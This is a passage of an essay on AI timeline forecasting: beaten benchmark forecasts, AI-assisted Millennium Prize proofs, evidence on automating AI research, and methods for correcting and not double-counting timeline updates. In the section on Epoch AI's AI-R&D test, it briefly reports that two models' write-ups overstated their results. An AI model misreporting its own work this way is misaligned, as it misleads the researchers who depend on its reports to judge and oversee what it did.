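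This problem could apply to the Riemann hypothesis. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians a 900-page draft proof written without AI, which they are still checking. If it is correct, people could prove the hypothesis without AI, though perhaps not by Alpöge's method.

Navier–Stokes is a clearer case of AI working alone, but people contributed to that result too. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent almost a year on closely related problems with a lot of help from AI, and OpenAI began only after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on drafts the pair had put into its programming tool, Codex. The company replied that its researchers and agents had seen none of the pair's work before its release, but that it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use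 of its products had helped improve its models. Cases like these are common enough that Epoch AI has added a "human + AI" label to its list of open problems.

The Clay Institute also waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. The only prize it has awarded came more than seven years after publication. Several LEAP panellists said such delays made a "yes" by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, however good AI became. The experts' 10% for 2027 is therefore partly a forecast about procedure, so it would be unfair to grade it purely as a forecast about mathematics. Their 20% for 2030 is harder to defend this way, because a proof published by the end of 2028 would leave time for the two-year minimum wait.

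The disagreement among the experts is more informative than their median. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. If LEAP counts either proof by then, the likelihood ratio will be at least 5 in favour of the optimists. In this field, taking test scores seriously led to better forecasts. The optimists had cited olympiad medals, FrontierMath scores and a statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company was within a year and a half of solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. The pessimists had argued that such scores didn't measure the creativity that research needs.

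Some forecasts were too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* records one person's 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. That missed by only about eight months, while the AI Impacts median of 2054 was still 28 years away when Navier–Stokes was solved. But a median of 2054 leaves plenty of probability for earlier dates, so the researchers may have thought a solution in 2026 was possible.

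Many people did not expect the Riemann hypothesis to be proved so soon either. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. But the two proofs are closer to one surprise than to two, because they came from the same generation of models within three months and Alpöge had worked on both subjects.

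### Whether mathematics is typical

Mathematics may be the field that suits AI best. A program can check a proof, so developers can train models on enormous numbers of attempts without paying anyone to mark them. OpenAI could also let thousands of agents try different ideas, because it had a reliable way to recognise a correct one. Most work has no such check. Williams suggests that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle to plan a wedding, because its ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming.

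AI research is the most important other field for timelines, because Lifland's short timeline depends on AI speeding it up. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

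GPT-5.6 Sol is also the model that Buckmaster and Alpöge mainly used in Codex, according to Willison's (2026) blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The model was helping two experts towards a major theorem, yet it did poorly when it had to invent a training method by itself. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the mathematicians were guiding it. A newer, stronger model solved Navier–Stokes, and Epoch AI's test didn't include it.

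*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) had earlier found a similar weakness. Agents did all the engineering on two research questions with unpublished answers, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Judging what a result means seems harder for AI than producing one, at least where no program can do the checking.

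The evidence from inside the companies is mixed. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI was writing most of its production code, but that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

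In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, nevertheless called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. He may have been speaking loosely, or the newest models may help more than those in use at the time of the report. The AI Futures Project estimates a speed-up of 1.7 times for Anthropic, much higher than anything in Google's report, but that estimate depends on one uncertain measurement.

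Even 1.7 is well short of what some researchers would find decisive. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which AI researchers named the evidence that would change their minds. They mentioned programming ability most often. One would look for AI that makes AI researchers ten times as productive, and several would consider AI research automated only when companies no longer needed researchers.

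Progress on tests carried over to research in mathematics much faster than most forecasters expected. In AI research, it has carried over to writing code, but the evidence that it has carried over to having good ideas is much weaker. Exam scores can therefore indicate ability outside exams, but this doesn't justify assuming that every other kind of work will follow mathematics within two years.

### Timelines that have already moved

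A beaten forecast is a reason to shorten a timeline only if the timeline doesn't already account for it. Many people have shortened their timelines since 2022. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts moved their date for AI that can do every task 13 years earlier from one survey to the next, and according to Alexander, discussion of AGI now mostly places it between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports surveys from 2012 and 2013 in which several groups of experts gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates between 2040 and 2050, with an overall median of 2040. In late 2026, Erdil gave the same year as his median for full automation. The match is probably a coincidence, since the experts surveyed knew nothing about large language models, but it is a reminder that AI can beat many forecasts of test scores without proving every old timeline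 too long.

In mid-2025, LEAP's expert panel put a 32% chance on AI having at least as much impact by 2040 as a "technology of the millennium", a category that includes the Industrial Revolution and so comes close to transformative AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the median expert expected an impact closer to that of electricity or the car, which LEAP calls a "technology of the century". For 2030, the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people in most fields, and a 28% chance to slow progress.

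Part of that 28% now looks out of date. In LEAP's description of slow progress, AI in 2030 would still "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems", but AI had already passed that point in mathematics by the autumn of 2026. The description also covers robots, driving and novels, so the panel could still choose it in 2030. The 2025 figures therefore need adjusting for the news since then, though experts in a newer survey may have already taken it into account.

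Patel's case shows how quickly evidence can change a forecaster's timeline. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, a week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics.

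Patel's change of mind carries some weight because he had been warning that impressive models were not yet useful. But it is one person's reading of results everyone else has seen, and he is extrapolating from mathematics to AI research, where the direct tests are much less encouraging. A reader who adopts his new timeline and then shortens it because AI beat the forecasts in mathematics would be counting the same evidence twice.

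Erdil gave his median of 2040 two weeks after Patel's essay and a week after Alpöge's announcement. He knew about the progress in mathematics, but he thinks full automation depends mostly on other things, so another beaten benchmark forecast would give him little reason to move his date. A large, well-measured speed-up in AI research would be a much better reason.

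## How to correct a timeline after forecasts have been beaten

Someone who decides that the beaten forecasts are relevant to their timeline still has to work out what to change, and the main options can move the timeline in opposite directions. Lifland admitted in 2022 that he was adjusting by how surprised he felt. He called this method brittle and doubted that more than a few people had a good enough model of AI to do better.

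### Four corrections

Emma is another invented observer. In mid-2022, before taking the beaten forecasts into account, she gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2050. The table assumes that her probabilities for the length of the wait follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so she gives a wait of over 56 years the same 20% chance as a wait of under 14.

| Correction | Median | Chance by 2036 |
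|---|---|---|
| None | 2050 | 20% |
| Move everything earlier, by cutting every wait by a third | 2041 | 36% |
| Widen the range by half | 2050 | 29% |
| Triple the odds on a view that predicted better | Somewhat earlier | 31% |
| Fall back on general rates of technological change | 2057 | 13% |

Moving the whole timeline earlier makes sense if the beaten forecasts consistently predicted progress that was too slow, and the timeline came from the same people or the same reasoning. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts shortened their timelines by a third between 2022 and 2023. For language models' test scores, the evidence of a bias towards slow forecasts is good enough to justify a correction like this. For transformative AI, a forecaster would also have to believe that the same bias applies.

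Widening the forecast range is the right response when results fall outside it on both sides, as they did in the Metaculus tournament that Prieto analysed. Lifland had the same problem on Metaculus, where his yes-or-no forecasts were well calibrated but too many numerical results fell in the tails of his distributions. Widening would change Emma's 20%–80% range from 2036–2078 to 2032–2101. Her median would not change, but she would have more reason to prepare for an early arrival.

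Emma could also give more weight to whoever predicted better. In the table's example, she starts with 20% on a view that gives transformative AI a 60% chance by 2036, and 80% on a view that gives it a 10% chance. A likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the faster view raises her weight on it to 43%. This works only if both sides gave probabilities for the same question and their timelines depend on the answer.

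The last option is to stop trusting detailed arguments about AI and use the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases. One of Lifland's readers suggested this in 2022, arguing that detailed views of AI had mostly turned out wrong. The reader got a median of about 35 years from a rough list of how long technical grand challenges had taken to solve, and proposed shortening it somewhat because machine learning was moving quickly. Lifland was sympathetic but wanted to see the list.

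The same reader also wanted forecasters to expect human-level AI sooner, but the two suggestions conflict, since 35 years is longer than Emma's 28. The outside view also depends on which cases count as similar. AI's founders were too optimistic, as Open Philanthropy (2016) also concluded, so someone who corrects for errors since the 1950s might move their timeline later, while someone who starts in 2021 would move it earlier. Falling back on the outside view is most reasonable when every detailed view has done badly, but by 2025 some were doing well.

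### Dividing by four

The 2021 contest suggests a simple way to choose how far to shift a timeline. *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt's review of the first results, reports that the forecasters expected a MATH score of just over 50% by June 2025, which was nearly four years away. AI reached roughly that score in under one year, about four times as fast as they expected. Emma's median for transformative AI is 28 years away. Dividing 28 by four gives seven, which would move the median to 2029.

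This calculation is unsound, partly because its result depends on which benchmark is used. MATH was the most extreme of the contest's four benchmarks. The MMLU forecasts would give a factor of at least three, but scores on the video test were only slightly ahead of the forecast, and AI did worse than expected on the doctored pictures. The same calculation using that last benchmark would put transformative AI after 2050.

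Dividing also assumes that the error would keep growing in proportion to the wait. But when scores are converted to log-odds, the MATH record after Minerva rose at roughly the yearly pace the forecasters had expected in 2021. That looks more like a single jump that put AI about three years ahead of schedule. Subtracting three years from Emma's date gives 2047, so the same miss supports either 2029 or 2047, depending on whether the error keeps growing or stays at three years, and one result isn't enough to tell which.

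The biggest problem is applying a single speed factor to all of AI. A factor measured on contest mathematics is weak evidence of how quickly AI will learn to manage a project, or how quickly companies will reorganise around AI.

The crude method would have done fairly well within mathematics. In response to Minerva, Lifland moved his median date for an olympiad gold medal from 2047 to 2033. Dividing the original 25-year wait by four would have given 2028, and AI won gold in July 2025. His correction was too small, and even dividing by four would have left the wait too long. The date of 2029 for transformative AI may also turn out to be close, but the MATH forecast would still have been a poor reason to believe it.

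A speed factor is more useful when it comes from many predictions. Kokotajlo writes a detailed scenario, waits, estimates how fast events are moving compared with it, and rescales the rest of its timeline. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he applied this method to automated coding, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. At 75% of the pace of *AI 2027*, this would happen in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. The result moved his own forecast by only one month, because three other methods had already given him similar dates. He chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

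### Changes of mind that a person can predict

If Emma has moved her timeline earlier every year and expects to do so again, she may be tempted to make next year's change now as well.

Joe Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* explains why this idea is only partly right. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election can predict that opening a newspaper will probably make them surer. That doesn't justify becoming surer now, because there is also a 1% chance that the newspaper will drop their confidence to zero. A well-calibrated person can therefore know the likely direction of their next update, but can't expect to move in that direction on average, when each possible move is weighted by its probability.

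A forecaster can reasonably shorten her timeline many times in a row. Suppose Emma gives transformative AI a 30% chance by some date, and sees a 10% chance that progress will stall next year. A stall would cut her estimate to 3%. If there is no stall, she should raise it to 33%, because 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 33% = 30%. She therefore has a 90% chance of raising her estimate a little, and could do so several years in a row. But this is reasonable only if she would lower her estimate sharply after a stall. If she can't name anything that would make her timeline much longer, she has probably been too slow to correct a bias.

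Carlsmith also argues that nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their probability will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. In 2021 Lifland gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance by 2036. By January 2026 his median for AGI was the start of 2035, so his probability for 2036 had passed 50%. If the two terms mean roughly the same thing, he should have given himself at most about a one-in-five chance of ever moving that far. This is some evidence that he started out too sceptical, but a one-in-five event can also happen by chance.

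Forecasters can also change their minds too much. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) tests for this by comparing movement with the fall in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squares of a person's changes in probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability, and it is highest at 50%. For someone who follows the rules of probability, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. A person who goes from 20% to 50% and back to 20% has a movement of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 but is as uncertain as before. One such path can be bad luck, but if many people's paths look like this, they are overreacting to news.

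Testing whether forecasters revise their views too much requires a series of probabilities for a fixed event, such as AGI by 2036. Most people who forecast AI publish only a median date, so this is hard to test.

### Counting one advance several times

Repeated updates in one direction may also mean that a person has already updated too far. A comment on *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* describes someone who keeps hearing that people have come to believe something, without learning why. Each new believer is weak evidence, but if the same fact persuaded all of them, the listener may count that fact many times. The listener should then undo part of the update instead of extrapolating from it.

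Several beaten forecasts can result from one advance, so adjusting a timeline for each of them risks counting that advance more than once. If Emma took three years off her timeline for each of four tests on which reasoning models beat the forecasts, she would shorten it by 12 years because of one advance. She can avoid this by asking whether each result would still have surprised her if she had already known how well reasoning models worked. The olympiad medal might not have surprised her, but a FrontierMath score of 94% by September 2026 probably would have, so it deserves some weight of its own.

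Adjusting a forecast toward other people's timelines is another way to count evidence twice. Lifland moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, and he recalls doing so at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. He may have learned new arguments from them, but he may also have been responding again to GPT-4, which had probably helped to shorten their timelines as well as his own.

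The forecast being corrected can also already reflect the surprising result. Emma's numbers are Lifland's from July 2022, after he had updated on Minerva's MATH result. Dividing his 28-year wait by four would have counted that result twice. His earlier median was 2060, and dividing the wait until then by four gives about 2031.

### Lifland and Barnett in 2022

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Lifland's medians from 2021 onwards. In 2021 he leaned towards long timelines because he thought people who work on AI safety were biased towards short ones. After the MATH result, his median moved from 2060 to 2050, and his chance of transformative AI by 2036 rose from just over 10% to about 20%. That rise corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2, similar to the ratios of 2 to 3 in Ana's example. He also attributed the change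 to Kokotajlo's work and to second thoughts about his own scepticism, so the MATH result accounts for only part of it.

This was a defensible response to one benchmark, and he sensibly cut a larger share of the expected wait from his olympiad forecast. He took another 19 years off his median by April 2025, which makes the first change look small in hindsight. But much of the evidence for the later changes, including GPT-4, didn't exist in July 2022, so they don't show that he misread the evidence he had then.

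Matthew Barnett had publicly offered a bet against short timelines, and a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator was one of the achievements that would count against him. After Google released Minerva, he cut his estimated chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, but moved his median date for AGI by only a few years.

He explained that he had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very hard. When he finally downloaded the problems, he found that many only required substituting numbers into formulas. The old record also came from a version of GPT-2, so it didn't show what larger models could do with the same training. He concluded that the test was easier than he had thought, and that he hadn't underestimated language models' mathematical ability by much.

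The person Barnett was arguing with drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They argued that if ordinary improvements could raise the score that much, existing models must already have had abilities nobody had noticed, which is a reason to expect AGI sooner. They offered a second bet that replaced MATH with something else. Barnett declined, saying he had been careless the first time and that good bets about timelines are very hard to write.

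Barnett was right that an easy test is weaker evidence. But if forecasts for MATH were beaten mostly because the test was easy, AI should have taken a long time to solve much harder mathematics, and it didn't. His explanation therefore looks too reassuring now, at least for mathematics. We can't tell whether a few years was too small a correction to the AGI timeline, because AGI hasn't arrived and mathematics may be a special case.

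### Later in 2025, sooner in 2026

The table gives medians for AGI, which the AI Futures Project defines as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022, before ChatGPT | 2029 | 2050 |
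| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo made his biggest timeline change before the 2021 contest. His median was about 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by that November, though the second date was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI. After that, beaten forecasts gave him little reason to move, and his median stayed between 2027 and 2030. The gap between his timeline and Lifland's shrank from 31 years to about four, almost entirely because Lifland moved. This is roughly what we would expect if Lifland had given more weight to the better predictor, although the two now work together and influence each other.

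Other forecasters followed a similar pattern. Most people who published more than one date moved it earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, Metaculus users, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved their dates later, while Todd moved his earlier. Those who changed their dates between January and April 2026 all moved them earlier. The forecasters define AGI differently, and some changed definitions between forecasts, so the direction of each change is more reliable than its size.

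In January, the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) said that short timelines had spread quickly through the AI world after the first reasoning models, and that forecasts in the second half of 2025 had become longer than they were before those models. Then programmers found that the newest AI agents could finish substantial projects by themselves. Kokotajlo and Lifland concluded that the length of task AI could handle was doubling every four to four and a half months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the task length needed for automated coding from three years to one.

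The 2025 revisions now seem to have gone in the wrong direction, but they weren't necessarily unreasonable. Lifland had found errors in his forecasting model and seen evidence that AI was slowing programmers down. Someone who responds properly to evidence will sometimes have to reverse a revision, and a shift of a few years is small compared with the uncertainty both men stated.

Several forecasters in 2026 changed their short-range forecasts much more than their timelines. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reported that he had greatly underestimated AI on software tasks that are easy to check. He had expected AI to handle such tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests, but the figure seemed to be about 20 times. He raised his chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15%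 to just under 30%. He did not apply the same fivefold correction to everything, because AI's judgment was improving more slowly and most AI research is not easy to check. He also warned against counting AI's help with research as another reason to shorten his timeline, since the timeline already assumed that help.

When Cotra more than quadrupled her task-length forecast for 2026, she kept her estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research that year at 10%. Others had told her that 10% was too high, and the new evidence persuaded her to keep it. If she would otherwise have lowered it, the evidence affected her estimate more than it appears.

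In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) estimated that his own timeline had shifted by about one year as of July 2026. He said the right change depends on what a person had predicted. The rapid growth in task length didn't change his estimate, because he had expected it. Useful agents and AI companies' revenue did, because both came sooner than he expected. AI's continuing trouble with messy practical work shifted his estimate in the opposite direction. He also quoted Christiano, who had written in March that AI was around the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines. Christiano had therefore given progress at least this fast about a 10% chance, and even a well-calibrated forecaster should sometimes see surprises of that size.

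### The LEAP panel

LEAP gives a better view of typical experts because its panellists answered the same question twice. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a "technology of the century" and 9 a "technology of the millennium". The Forecasting Research Institute compared the ratings that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in mid-2025 with those they gave in April and May 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants changed their rating by no more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

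The experts' chance of level 9 or above, the part of the scale closest to transformative AI, rose only from 32% to 35%.

In the 2026 survey, the median date for AGI was also 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These are forecasts of when more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists, assuming that this happens before 2100. AGI here means an affordable AI product that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job. Someone who expects such a system in 2035, followed by five years of argument about whether it qualifies, should therefore answer 2040.

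The experts' dates assume that the panel will agree before 2100, but the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Without this assumption, the date with an even chance moves later, from 2050 to about 2057, based on interpolating between 2050 and the experts' 75% date of 2065. LEAP's 2025 figures of 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress are forecasts of how panellists will vote in 2030. They don't show how confident the forecasters were, because someone certain that 23% would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as someone who was guessing.

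The panel probably corrected its forecasts of AI's abilities too little, since AI nearly reached the panel's median forecast for the year's task length before the survey closed. It is too early to say whether a shift of 0.2 or 0.4 points in the forecast of impact by 2040 was too small or too large. AI's measured effects on the economy were still modest in the spring of 2026, and a panellist who expected faster progress in AI but slow adoption could reasonably have changed their answer very little.
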